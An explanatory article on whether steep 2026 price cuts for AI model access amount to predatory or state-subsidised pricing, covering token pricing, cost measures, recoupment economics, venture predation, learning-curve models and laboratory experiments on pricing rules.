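# State-backed losses and predatory pricing in AI services

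## Prices, costs and losses in the market for AI services

Predatory pricing means accepting losses to drive out, discipline or deter rivals, and so gain or keep market power. Most competition laws forbid it in some form, though courts and economists disagree about how often it happens and how to recognise it. It has become an issue in artificial intelligence because companies that sell access to AI models cut their prices steeply in 2026 while some of the largest were losing money. Governments in China, the United States, Europe and the Gulf also support parts of the industry with capital, cheap inputs or guaranteed purchases. A state-backed company might be able to sell below cost for longer than any private rival could bear. It is hard to tell whether any company is doing this, because prices have to be compared with costs, and most costs in this industry are hidden.

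### What the companies sell

The models at issue take in text, and often images, and produce text or computer code. A developer first trains a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the output is useful. Customers pay for inference, the separate process of running the trained model to answer requests.

Businesses mostly buy AI services through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to a model. The unit of sale is the token, which can be a word, a number or a punctuation mark, according to *Models & Pricing* by DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou. China adopted an official term for the token in March 2026, and Xinhua's *China rolls out "token factories" to drive AI economy* (2026) compared its role to that of the kilowatt-hour. Unlike kilowatt-hours, which are the same from every supplier, tokens from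 different models differ in what they cost to produce and what they are worth to the buyer, as Zhou's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) points out.

Sellers charge one rate for input tokens (the request), a higher rate for output tokens (the reply) and a much lower rate for cached input, which is text the model has already processed and whose intermediate results the seller has kept. A coding agent is a program that lets a model work through a task in many steps, sending the whole conversation back at each step. A step with 95,000 cached tokens, 5,000 new ones and a reply of 1,000 costs about 1.5 cents on DeepSeek's V4-Pro model at the peak rates of August 2026, but would cost nearly 14 cents without the cache. A customer's bill can therefore fall sharply while the advertised input and output prices stay the same. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5.1 in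 September 2026, it kept both prices unchanged but cut the cached rate by 75%. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, estimates that this made the model 70 to 75% cheaper for coding agents.

Consumers more often pay a flat monthly fee. Google lowered its entry-level plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026). A subscriber who asks one question a week pays the same as one who works with the model all day, so the seller's margin depends on average use. Free chatbots are the extreme case, with a price of zero and a cap on use.

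Some developers also publish their models' weights, which lets other companies run the models and sell the output where the licence allows it. Before its price rise of August 2026, DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens for V4-Flash. An outside host sold the same model for $0.09 and $0.18, according to Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, but charged about seven times as much as DeepSeek for cached text. Customers can also run the models themselves. Liu (2026), in *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, describes an entrepreneur in Los Angeles who put GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, on a local server and gave it some of the work he had been doing with Claude. Moonshot AI published the full weights of its Kimi K3 but used the licence to restrict large cloud companies from selling it as a service, according to Xinhua's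 *오픈AI발 가격 경쟁에 중국 LLM도 가세...상용화 역량이 성패 가른다* (2026).

### What "cost" means

A fixed cost stays the same however much a company produces, and a variable cost rises and falls with output. Marginal cost is the extra cost of producing one more unit. A sunk cost is money that a company has spent and cannot get back.

Training is a fixed cost because the developer pays the same however many tokens customers later use. Once training ends, the cost is also sunk, because the developer cannot recover the money spent on electricity and computing. A data centre is also a fixed cost, but only partly sunk, because its owner can sell the chips or rent them out. Inference is mostly a variable cost for a company that rents chips by the hour. For a company that owns its chips, the hardware is a fixed cost in the short run and electricity is the main variable cost. Marginal cost also depends on the time of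 day. When chips are idle at night, one more request costs little beyond the electricity needed to answer it. At a busy hour, that request displaces another customer's or adds to the case for buying more chips.

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on training a model, pays $1 in inference costs per million tokens and charges $3. If it sells 20 trillion tokens over the model's life, it takes in $60 million and spends $20 million on inference, so it loses $60 million once training is included. Its average variable cost (AVC, the variable costs divided by output) is $1 per million tokens, and its average total cost (ATC, all fixed and variable costs divided by output) is $6. The $3 price is therefore three times AVC but half of ATC. If the developer instead sells 100 trillion tokens at the same price, ATC falls to $2 and it makes a profit of $100 million.

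Whether a price is "below cost" depends on which costs are counted. For a product with heavy training costs, it also depends on future sales, which nobody knows when the company sets its price. Courts and regulators use several different measures, and companies have their own. According to Zhou, Chinese developers that base their prices on cost count computing, networking, storage and maintenance, but leave out past research, sales and salaries. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that the API business aimed to recover its spending on equipment within ten months. If the equipment lasts five years, it would bring in six times what it cost, a gross margin of about 83% when only equipment is counted. Zhou adds that The Information, a technology news site, reported an actual figure of 82.9% for the first seven months of the year. Such a margin would put DeepSeek's prices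 far above its running costs, though they may not cover research and training.

### Five things that a low price can involve

Company losses, below-cost pricing, predatory pricing, subsidised pricing and dumping can each occur entirely or almost entirely without the others, but commentary on AI prices often treats them as the same thing.

| Term | Meaning | An example of it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-making company | Total costs exceed total income over a period | A developer earns back everything it spent on its current model, training included, and then spends more than the profit on training the next one |
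| Below-cost price | A price lower than a stated measure of cost | A profitable software company gives new customers a free month of its chatbot. Zero is below AVC, but the company has many strong rivals and expects none to leave |
| Predatory price | A price at which the seller accepts losses in order to drive out, discipline or deter rivals and gain or keep market power | A profitable cloud company sells a transcription service for $2, with an AVC of $1 and an ATC of $3, until its only rival closes. It then charges $5 |
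| Subsidised price | A price that government support makes lower than it would otherwise be | A city pays half of a data centre's electricity bill. The owner passes the saving on to customers and still covers all its remaining costs |
| Dumped price | An export price below normal value, usually the home price or the cost of production | A maker of AI servers, with total costs of $20,000 per machine, charges $30,000 at home and $25,000 abroad |

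Predatory pricing is hard to separate cleanly from below-cost pricing, because it requires the seller to give something up. The cloud company's $2 price is above its average variable cost (AVC) but below its average total cost (ATC), so it is predatory under either measure but below cost only under ATC. The price is predatory because of the plan it serves, and the same $2 price from a newcomer trying to win its first customers would be ordinary competition.

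Everyday usage blurs the terms further. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* described low-cost chatbot subscriptions as "among the most heavily subsidized", meaning that investors' money kept them cheap. In trade law, only support from a government or public body counts as a subsidy. Covering one product's losses with another's profits is cross-subsidy. Axios also reported that Anthropic's margins had risen to about 40% in 2025 and that the company was still losing money. A company can have positive margins and still lose money, as the developer with the $100 million model did. Dumping is a concept from the trade rules for goods, so it applies to tokens sold across a border only by analogy.

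### The price cuts of 2024 to 2026

The first big round of price cuts came in China. In May 2024 DeepSeek launched its V2 model at about 1 yuan (14 US cents) per million input tokens, and by the end of the month Alibaba had cut the price of one of its models by 97% and Baidu had made two of its smaller ones free. DeepSeek became known worldwide in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through problems step by step. It charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable o1. PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Offers Steep Off-Peak Discounts to Spread Out Demand* reported that a month later DeepSeek introduced off-peak discounts of up to 75%.

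Some prices rose early in 2026, according to Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026), before DeepSeek cut the price of V4-Pro by 75% in late May and the phone and car maker Xiaomi cut the prices of its MiMo-V2.5 models by up to 99%. Other Chinese companies followed in June. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) lists a cut of nearly 70% on one of Tencent's own models, a half-price launch by MiniMax, a half-price promotion by Alibaba and a new video model from ByteDance, TikTok's parent, at half the price of the standard version. An unnamed industry insider told Global Times, a state-run newspaper, that DeepSeek's price was approaching the cost of the electricity used to generate the tokens. That claim is hard to reconcile with a gross margin of 82.9% over a period that includes the two months after the cut, and neither comes from published accounts.

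American developers changed their pricing next. On 11 June Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI was considering cuts because it expected Anthropic to make them. On 30 July OpenAI lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. It also cut the price of the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. On 10 August Anthropic dropped a planned increase for Claude Sonnet 5 and kept the launch price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, at $4.40 per million output tokens, still cost less than half as much as Sonnet 5 for output.

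OpenAI attributed its price cuts to efficiency. Its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) credited one line of engineering work with helping to lower the cost of serving a model by 20%, and another with producing tokens more than 15% more efficiently. Even combined in full, those gains come to roughly 30%, so most of an 80% cut must have come from other savings, a thinner margin or an opening price well above cost. Competition probably played a part. Reuters' *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* (2026) described the move in the context of competition from cheaper Chinese models, and Woolf notes that at its old price Luna would have lost to DeepSeek's V4-Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported a view in the industry that OpenAI meant to raise barriers to entry and squeeze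 competitors that rent their computing and do not yet make a profit. That comes close to an accusation of predation, but Xinhua named no one who held the view and gave no evidence that Luna's new price was below any measure of cost.

DeepSeek, meanwhile, told customers at the end of June that it would double its rates during working hours in Beijing, according to *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026). A much larger increase took effect on 16 August. *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) reports that the price of a million output tokens rose from $0.28 to $1.32 at peak hours for V4-Flash, and from $0.87 to $3.96 for V4-Pro. Off-peak rates were half the new peak rates, but still more than twice the old ones. Scarcity seems a better explanation than recoupment, the recovery of earlier losses through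 higher profits once rivals have gone or weakened, because DeepSeek's rivals were still in the market and several had just cut their own prices. DeepSeek said that it wanted to allocate resources more reasonably, and *The AI token takeover in China* (The Business Times, 2026) had described in July how demand for tokens was outrunning the supply of chips and memory.

Price cuts resumed in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10, half the price of its already discounted predecessor. On the same day, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 at 20% less than Opus 5. DeepSeek lowered some of its prices with V4.1 Flash and kept the gap between its peak and off-peak prices. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that by late October, the spending-management company Ramp's index of what American businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic per token was 48% below its February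 peak. A broader index from the data company Silicon Data had fallen 54% since late May. Such averages overstate the price cuts because they also fall when customers switch to cheaper models or when agents reuse more cached text.

Average prices, weighted by tokens sold, fell again in November, to 39% below their October level, while paid use rose 79%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Microsoft offered a new coding model at a promotional price, according to Jones's *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Challenges OpenAI on AI Coding Costs* (2026). Chinese developers sold tokens in the Double 11 shopping festival for the first time. Wang and Ma's *Tokens join China's Double 11 for first time* (2026) found discounts of up to 50% on selected products, although Yicai Global's *Chinese LLM Firms Launch Double 11 Campaigns to Boost Token Awareness*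 had reported in late October that token prices were largely unchanged.

Rents for GPUs, the chips that run the models, rose over the year. Phillips (2026) concludes in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the industry's prices are below its costs and falling further. Rising rents and falling token prices alone do not establish that. The cost of a token is a chip's hourly rent divided by the number of tokens it produces in an hour. If rents rise by 20% while output per chip doubles, each token costs 40% less to make.

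### How long, and what for

Whether a technology company with state support can keep selling below cost without limit depends on how large the losses are, who covers them, and what would make the funder stop. Budgets, accounts and the record of past rescues provide evidence on these points. A separate question is whether a given low price is predatory, which depends on the company's purpose and on the market. The relevant evidence is what the company gives up, which rivals it could push out, and whether it could later raise its prices without drawing those rivals back.

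The ability to sustain losses and the intent to drive out competitors don't always go together. A state-owned laboratory might run at a loss for decades because a ministry wants cheap AI in schools, and never intend to raise its prices. A private company with enough cash for twelve months might sell at a loss to drive out a competitor that has enough for six.

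## When a deliberate loss pays, and when it is an investment

Predatory pricing is a kind of investment, and it works only if four things are true:

1. The company gives up profit that it could have earned at a higher price.
2. Because of the low price, rivals leave the market, stay out of it or stop competing hard.
3. Entry stays difficult afterwards, so the company can raise its price without attracting new rivals.
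4. The extra profit from the higher price exceeds the profit that the company gave up.

In the form of an inequality, the last condition is:

chance of success × discounted later gains > discounted losses

or, in symbols, p × Σ Gₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ > Σ Lₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ. Here Lₜ is the profit given up in year t, Gₜ is the extra profit in year t if the plan works, p is the probability that it works and r is the annual discount rate. Discounting is needed because later money is worth less: at 10% a year, $110 in a year's time is worth $100 today. The gain G is only the profit above what the company would have earned with its rivals still in the market.

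Suppose a company loses $2 billion a year for three years, and its discount rate is 10%. By the end of the third year the losses, with interest, come to $6.6 billion. To recover them over the following five years, the company needs about $1.75 billion a year in extra profit, even if the plan is certain to work. At even odds it needs twice as much, $3.5 billion a year, because half the time it gets nothing. Even odds are not especially pessimistic, since a 70% chance that rivals leave and a 70% chance that nobody replaces them give the plan a 49% chance of working. If new rivals would arrive after two years instead of five, the company needs $3.8 billion a year even if success is certain.

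### The case that it rarely pays

Standard Oil, the American refining monopoly, was the classic example of a predator. In 1958 John McGee, a Chicago school economist, reviewed the record of the court case against the company and concluded that there was no evidence it had driven out rivals by cutting prices. He also argued that trying would have been foolish, for reasons set out in *Venture Predation* (Wansley and Weinstein, 2023).

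A predator has to serve the customers it attracts, so it loses more than its victims. With three quarters of the market and the same unit costs as everyone else, it loses three times as much as all its rivals together. The rivals can shut down for a while, leave it with all the sales and all the losses, and reopen when it raises its prices. Even if they never return, high prices should draw in newcomers. And if the aim is monopoly, buying the rivals is quicker, because the monopoly profits begin at once. (A purchase and a price war can go together, though, since a rival that is losing money sells for less.)

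In 1971 Roland Koller started with 123 federal predatory pricing cases and examined 26 that the plaintiff had won after a substantial trial. He found deliberate predation in seven of them, and it succeeded in four. Only one of those four ended with the simple elimination of a rival, while the other three led to a merger or collusion. The US Supreme Court took a similar view in 1986, writing that predatory schemes are "rarely tried, and even more rarely successful", and it later made likely recoupment of the losses part of the legal test.

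The historical evidence is too weak to justify that confidence. Koller himself conceded that predation might be rare because it was illegal, and that a predator and victim who end up merging or colluding have little reason to go to court. Christopher Leslie, a legal scholar who re-examined the Standard Oil case, found McGee's evidence ambiguous and cited later research showing that the company had priced below its costs. McGee's theoretical points are harder to dismiss, but they rest on the assumption that everyone knows everyone else's costs and intentions.

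### Why rivals might leave anyway

A victim can wait out a price war only if lenders or investors will fund it. They often can't tell whether a company is doing badly because of a rival's prices or because of its own management, so they protect themselves by cutting funding to companies with poor results. Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein showed in 1990 that a rival with plenty of cash can exploit this by cutting prices to make the victim's results poor. Economists call this the long-purse theory. It is an answer to McGee's point about relative losses, because a predator can lose three times as much as its victim and still win if it has ten times the money.

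The usual example is cable television in Sacramento in the 1980s, though the incumbent there may not have needed to lose any money. When a well-financed newcomer built a network and began signing up customers, the incumbent cut its prices drastically, and the newcomer's backers stopped funding it. *Hunting Unicorns* (Edlin, Roux and colleagues, 2019) finds no sign that the incumbent's discounted prices were below its own costs.

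A deliberate loss can also pay by building a reputation for fighting. Suppose a company sells in 20 cities, fighting off an entrant costs it $10 million, and keeping a city to itself is worth $3 million. A fight over one city loses $7 million. If the same fight deters entrants in the other 19, it secures $60 million for $10 million. But rivals can reason ahead. In the last city the company has no more entrants to deter, so it wouldn't fight there. Fighting in the city before would then deter no one, so it wouldn't fight there either, and so on back to the first. In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a little doubt is enough to defeat this reasoning. If rivals think the company might be the kind that always fights, it has a reason to keep fighting to maintain that belief.

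Rivals may also mistake a low price for a sign that the company has found a cheaper way to produce, and leave a market where they could have survived.

The gains from a deliberate loss can also come from a different market. Crocioni and Giardino-Karlinger, writing in CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Predatory Pricing* (2022), point out that a reputation for toughness, or a rival's loss of funding, can protect a company in every market where it might compete with that rival. A platform with two groups of users may even recover its losses from one group while it is still undercutting rivals for the other. Crocioni and Giardino-Karlinger add that none of the standard theories requires a price below short-run marginal cost.

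These models show that predation can be rational, but they don't show that it is common. Researchers took longer to find real examples. Edlin and colleagues cite studies that identify predation in British shipping between 1879 and 1929, in the American sugar industry before the First World War and in disk drives.

### Venture predation

Wansley and Weinstein think examples of predatory pricing are easy to find among start-ups. In what they call venture predation, venture capitalists fund a young company so that it can price below its costs, push rivals out and gain a large share of the market. The early investors and founders then sell their shares. They can profit even if the company never recovers its losses, as long as the buyers believe that it might.

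Uber, the ride-hailing company, is their main case. It raised around $24 billion from private investors, spent heavily on cheap fares and driver bonuses, and reported operating losses of about $12 billion from 2014 to 2018. Benchmark, a venture capital firm that had invested $9 million at an early stage, made about $5.8 billion, but Uber itself still had its losses to recoup. With interest at 10%, they had grown to nearly $14 billion by the end of 2018, and recovering them in five years would have taken about $3.6 billion of extra profit a year. These losses overstate the cost of the price war because Uber was also spending on self-driving cars. Uber did not report an operating profit until the second quarter of 2023. Fares on Uber and its rival Lyft rose by 92% between January 2018 and July 2021, although the news report that gave this figure attributed the rise to a shortage of drivers.

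Wansley and Weinstein argue that investors who buy late can be acting rationally, because a small chance of a monopoly can be worth a great deal. If a buyer sees one chance in ten that a company will be worth $300 billion, and otherwise nothing, $30 billion is a fair price for it. So the recoupment inequality still applies, but to the buyers' beliefs. When those beliefs change, the funding stops. WeWork, which rented out shared offices, unravelled soon after it filed its accounts for a stock market listing.

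Bird, a scooter rental company, shows how the strategy fails when competitors can enter the market easily. Lime and several other well-funded start-ups put their own scooters on the streets, and Lime at first charged even less. Bird more than doubled its price per minute in 2019, and its books showed a net loss of $9.66 for every $10 of revenue. Its founder had already sold $44 million of his shares.

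Uber's low fares were less clearly predatory than Wansley and Weinstein suggest. They argue that its app was easy to copy and that it had no lasting cost advantage, so they attribute its success to the subsidies. But a company that sincerely expects its costs to fall will also lose money for years, and may turn out to be wrong.

### Other reasons to sell at a loss

A free trial lets customers find out whether a product is any good. A supermarket may sell milk at a loss because people who come in for milk buy other things. A new company may open with a low price to win customers quickly, which is known as penetration pricing. If a free chatbot costs $1.50 a month to run for each user and advertisers pay $2 for that user's attention, the company makes 50 cents per user each month. Wansley and Weinstein accept that payments from both users and advertisers must be counted before calling such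 a price predatory.

Network effects give a stronger reason to accept early losses. A service has network effects when each new user makes it more valuable to the others. A home rental site needs owners to attract guests and guests to attract owners, so it may have to pay one group or both to join at first. Uber's early subsidies also solved this problem, but Wansley and Weinstein object that the subsidies continued long after Uber had enough drivers and riders.

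Learning by doing means that costs fall as a company gains production experience. If unit cost falls by 25% each time cumulative output doubles, and the first unit costs $10, the second costs $7.50, the fourth about $5.60 and the eighth about $4.20. A sale today therefore earns revenue and also lowers the cost of supplying later ones. Even a monopolist with no rival to exclude can have reason to charge less than the price that would maximize its current profit.

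### Learning or excluding

Investment and predation are hard to separate because the same sale moves the seller down its learning curve and keeps a rival from moving down its own. *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (Cabral and Riordan, 1994) showed that learning can produce a theory of predation once companies have fixed costs they could avoid by leaving the market. *The Learning Curve, Predation, Antitrust, and Welfare* (Cabral and Riordan, 1997) concluded that a price below cost is neither necessary nor sufficient for predation, and that a ban might help or harm consumers.

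Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2014), in *The Economics of Predation*, separate the two motives mathematically. In their model, two companies compete for one customer at a time, each sale lowers the winner's future costs, and either company may leave. The price that a company chooses satisfies

marginal revenue − marginal cost + A + qD = 0

Marginal revenue is what the company gains today by cutting its price just enough to sell slightly more. A is the value to the company of the experience it gains. D is the harm it avoids by keeping the rival from gaining experience, and q is the chance that the rival would win the customer if the company didn't. When A or D is large, the company accepts less profit today and may charge less than marginal cost.

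They then solved the model by computer, assuming that the first unit costs 10 and each doubling of experience cuts costs by 25%. The same costs and demand led to very different outcomes, depending on what the companies expected of each other. In a peaceful outcome, both open at a price of 5.05, about half of marginal cost, neither leaves, and both charge 5.24 in the long run. In an aggressive outcome, both offer to pay 34.78 to win the first customer. The winner then charges 0.08 while its next unit costs 7.50, and the loser has a 22% chance of leaving in each period until it makes a sale. Once the loser has left, the survivor charges about 8.60.

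An investigator who saw only a launch price of half of marginal cost could therefore be looking at the peaceful outcome. Besanko and colleagues found aggressive outcomes across a wide range of learning rates, and even where there was almost no learning, provided the products were close substitutes. However, they modelled only two companies. With more rivals, a price war is less attractive because one company bears the losses of driving a rival out while every survivor benefits.

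Next they asked what would happen if a regulator could make companies ignore certain motives when setting prices. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. The figures below are averages over many combinations of learning rate and product similarity.

| What companies must ignore | Long-run price | Long-run consumer surplus per period | Discounted consumer surplus, early periods included |
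|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.7 | 4.6 | 124 |
| Every future benefit of a low price | 5.9 | 5.4 | 70 |
| The benefit of keeping the rival from learning | 5.9 | 5.5 | 121 |
| The benefit of making the rival more likely to leave | 6.4 | 4.9 | 122 |

Treating every sacrifice of current profit as predatory does the most harm. It lowers prices in the long run, but consumers lose so many early bargains that their discounted surplus falls by more than 40%. The narrower rules harm today's buyers only slightly, but they require a regulator with access to each company's internal calculations.

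The most useful fact to establish is whether the low price would have been worth charging if the rival had been certain to stay. On this basis, Cabral and Riordan call a price predatory if a different price would have made the rival more likely to survive and would also have been more profitable had the rival's survival not been at stake. *Sacrifice tests for predation in a dynamic pricing model (2016)* turns this definition and a similar one into tests that separate sacrifices made to exclude a rival from those made to become more efficient.

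Suppose a company can charge $2 or $3 per million tokens, and choosing $2 costs it $100 million in current profit. If it learns from the extra business how to run its chips better and saves $130 million later, in today's money, the $2 price pays for itself even if the rival stays. If it saves only $60 million, it is $40 million short, and something else has to explain the price. If the company's own forecasts show it recovering that $40 million only through the rival's departure, and the $3 price would have made that departure less likely, the $2 price is predatory.

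Forecasts made before the price cut are the best evidence of why a firm took the loss, but outsiders rarely see them. Outsiders can check whether costs fall with volume, whether the discounts end once the learning or the network is in place, and who receives them. Uber tracked drivers who also worked for Lyft and offered them bonuses, which is hard to explain as learning. But a firm may target a rival's best customers just because they are the most valuable ones to win, so targeting alone doesn't settle the question.

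### An experiment with four rules

The predators discussed so far accept a loss, but a company with lower costs than its rivals may be able to exclude them at a profit. Because it accepts no loss, its pricing isn't predatory in the sense used here, but consumers can still end up facing a monopoly. Real markets offer little evidence on how different rules would affect this, because companies that are deterred from entering can't be observed. Edlin and colleagues therefore studied the question in a laboratory market.

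In 2015, 228 students at the University of Hamburg took part in a market experiment that paid them according to the profits they made. In each game, one student ran an established company with a unit cost of 20, and another could enter with a unit cost of 30. Each company also paid 250 for every period it was in the market and earned 50 for every period it stayed out. Customers always bought from the cheaper seller, and the number of units they bought was 80 minus the price. A game lasted four periods. The newcomer could not enter in the first period, and a company that left could not return. Each student played seven games, with new partners and roles drawn at random.

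With these numbers, the established company earns most by charging 50 when it has no competitor, and the newcomer can't cover its costs if the established company charges 37 or less. Each student played under one of four sets of rules. The first had no restrictions. The second barred the established company from responding to entry with a price below cost, a simplified version of American law without its recoupment requirement. The third, proposed by William Baumol in 1979, stopped a company that drove out a rival from raising its price afterwards. The fourth, proposed in 2002 by Aaron Edlin, one of the experimenters, stopped the established company from cutting its price by more than 20% in response to entry.

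| Rule | Average price before entry | Established companies' prices of 37 or less after entry | Share of periods with two companies, last three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 49.6 | 75% | 18% |
| No price below cost | 49.1 | 69% | 12% |
| No price rise after the rival leaves | 50.0 | 66% | 21% |
| No cut above 20% after entry | 46.2 | 50% | 28% |

Without restrictions, no established company charged less than its own unit cost after a newcomer entered, and none needed to in order to drive newcomers out. Newcomers lost an average of 235 per period while competing with the established company, and 61% of those that entered early enough to leave did so. The survivors went back to charging about 50. Students learned from this, and the share of newcomers who entered fell from 96% in the first game to 42% in the seventh. The ban on pricing below cost made little difference, as theory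 predicts, because established companies weren't pricing below cost without it.

Both of the other rules helped consumers. Edlin's rule lowered prices before entry, because a company that had been charging 50 could no longer cut its price far enough to repel a newcomer. Baumol's rule lowered the average price after a rival's exit to 39. In the last three games, consumer surplus averaged 697 per period under Edlin's rule and 664 under Baumol's, compared with 565 in the two other groups combined. Both rules also weakened competition while two companies were in the market. Total welfare, which includes company profits, was lowest under Edlin's rule because it attracted newcomers with higher costs, who duplicated the fixed costs. Under Baumol's rule, total welfare was about the same as with no rule.

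Students in a four-period game are very different from the managers of an AI company, and the experiment fixed everyone's costs and made them public. Edlin and colleagues acknowledge that a rule about price changes is hard to apply when a company charges many prices or when quality varies over time. Both are true of AI services, whose costs also fall quickly. If OpenAI had been a dominant company responding to a new entrant, its 80% cut to the price of GPT-5.6 Luna would have broken the 20% limit, no matter how much of the cut came from greater efficiency.

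## How state backing changes the price a company wants to charge

A private company that plans to lose money has to expect to recover it later, or persuade its investors that it will. A state-backed company may not need to. Whether it will charge less depends on the form of the backing. Some kinds of support reduce the cost of an extra sale, while others only help the company survive. State ownership can also change the company's goals.

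### What each kind of support does to a price

A company has state backing if a government owns it, provides it with money or cheap inputs, guarantees purchases from it, or is expected to rescue it. To see how these differ, suppose a company is the only seller of its product. Nobody buys at $6, and each $1 off the price sells one more unit, so demand is P = 6 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units sold. Each unit costs $4 to make. The company makes the most profit at $5, where it sells one unit and earns $1.

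If the government pays $2 towards every unit, the company's own cost per unit falls to $2 and its best price falls to $4. It sells two units at that price, so the support costs the government $4. If the government gives the company the same $4 as a grant instead, the company keeps the money and its best price stays at $5, because the grant doesn't depend on how much it sells.

The grant matters if the company would otherwise close. With fixed costs of $3, it would lose $2 even at its best price, and a grant of $2 or more would keep it in business. If there are several sellers, one more company staying open can push prices down even though no seller's marginal cost has changed.

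| Kind of support | What it changes | Effect on the price, if the company only wants profit |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap electricity, or a discount on each hour of rented computing | Marginal cost | Lowers it |
| A free data centre, or a grant for training a model | Fixed cost | None directly, but may keep the company in the market |
| Cheap credit | The fixed cost of existing equipment and the cost of adding more | Little at first, lower if the company expands |
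| Shares bought by a state fund | How long the company can bear losses | None directly, but makes a price war affordable |
| Guaranteed purchases | Income, and sometimes experience that reduces later costs | None directly. Lower later if costs fall with volume, higher for other customers if capacity is short |
| Expected rescue | Fear of failure | None on a safe sale, but makes a risky price cut more attractive |
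| Ownership | The company's aims | Depends on what the owner wants |

The amount of state money is a poor guide to its effect on prices. A government that pays part of a developer's hourly chip rent lowers the marginal cost of inference. If it spends the same sum buying chips for the developer, it lowers a fixed cost, and the price of tokens may not change.

*Subsidies to Public Firms and Competition Modes under a Mixed Duopoly* (Higashida, 2018) tested a similar difference on undergraduates at Kwansei Gakuin University in Japan. The students played in pairs, one running a private company and the other a state-owned one. In each round, both chose how much capacity to build, at a cost of 20 per unit, and then set their prices. The student running the private company earned its profit. The student running the state company earned 0.7 times its profit, plus a bonus of 1 for each unit sold. Partway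 through three of the sessions, that bonus rose to 4. Partway through three others, it stayed at 1, but the student also began to receive 3 for each unit of capacity, used or not.

When the sales bonus rose, both companies cut their prices. With the capacity bonus, the state company built more, but its private rival built so much less that total capacity fell, and prices did not come down. The combined gains of buyers and both companies rose with the larger sales bonus and fell with the capacity bonus. The evidence is weak, since market-wide prices and quantities changed clearly in only one of the three sessions with the larger sales bonus. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that state funding for data centres makes tokens cheaper.

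### The soft budget constraint

In 1979 and 1980 the Hungarian economist János Kornai wrote that socialist enterprises paid little attention to profit because they knew the state would cover their losses. He said these enterprises had a soft budget constraint, whereas a company that must close when its money runs out has a hard one.

Suppose a price cut has a 30% chance of bringing in $200 million and a 70% chance of losing $100 million. On average it loses $10 million, so a company that bears its own losses should refuse it. If the state would cover half the loss, the cut is worth $25 million to the company on average, and if the state would cover all of it, $60 million. State backing makes the gamble no better for the country as a whole, because it only shifts some or all of the loss from the company to the state.

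Governments often rescue companies to save jobs, but *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) gives a financial reason that would apply even without political pressure. Suppose a state bank lends a developer $100 million for a model that should be ready in a year. After a year, the developer needs another $100 million to finish, and the finished project will return $150 million to the bank. The bank would have refused the first loan if it had known it would have to lend $200 million to get back $150 million. But that loan is already spent, so the bank will lose $100 million if it stops and $50 million if it continues. It therefore makes the second loan.

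Developers can foresee that the bank will keep funding a poor project. If they gain salary or reputation from finishing a project, they will apply for money even when they know it is poor. The bank would like to threaten to stop funding them, but they would not believe the threat.

Dewatripont and Maskin show that dividing the money among several lenders can make the threat to stop funding a poor project believable. A lender with only $100 million has to bring in a second lender to finish the project. The second lender can't see how carefully the first has supervised the work, and it takes a share of the proceeds. The first lender therefore has less reason to supervise, and the project becomes less valuable. If finishing it would now return only $90 million, nobody will put in another $100 million. Developers with poor projects expect this, so they don't apply.

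The drawback of this discipline is that divided lenders may also abandon slow projects that would have been very profitable. An AI laboratory that needs ten years of funding could be one of these or a poor project, and its funder may not be able to tell which. A single rich investor would face the same temptation as a government to keep funding a poor project. However, Dewatripont and Maskin argue that the difference between having one funder and having several is greater when the single funder cares about the benefit to society instead of its own profit.

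An expected rescue doesn't by itself give a company a reason to charge less. The single seller with a unit cost of $4 would still charge $5 if it cared only about profit. But the rescue removes the penalty for pursuing other aims. It can also protect a company from predation, since a rival's large financial reserves are of little use against a state-backed company.

### Companies that want to be large

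*Incentives for Anticompetitive Behavior by Public Enterprises* (Sappington and Sidak, 2003) models a state-owned company that gives some weight to the interests of taxpayers, its managers, its customers, its rival and its rival's customers. It then concentrates on taxpayers, who want profit, and managers, who want a large organisation. People often judge managers by the size of the organisation they run, and the managers of a state company needn't fear a takeover if profits are low. The officials who supervise them may also prefer more output and more jobs.

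Using revenue as the measure of size, Sappington and Sidak assume that the company maximises

w × revenue + (1 − w) × profit

where w is a number between 0 and 1. Profit is revenue minus cost, so this is the same as maximising

revenue − (1 − w) × cost

A company with w = ½ counts only half of its costs when it decides what to charge. It behaves as if somebody were subsidising its production, even if nobody is. For the single seller facing P = 6 − Q, the results are:

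| Weight on revenue (w) | Unit cost that the company takes into account | Price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (profit only) | $4 | $5 | 1 | $1 |
| ½ (equal weight) | $2 | $4 | 2 | $0 |
| 1 (revenue only) | $0 | $3 | 3 | −$3 |

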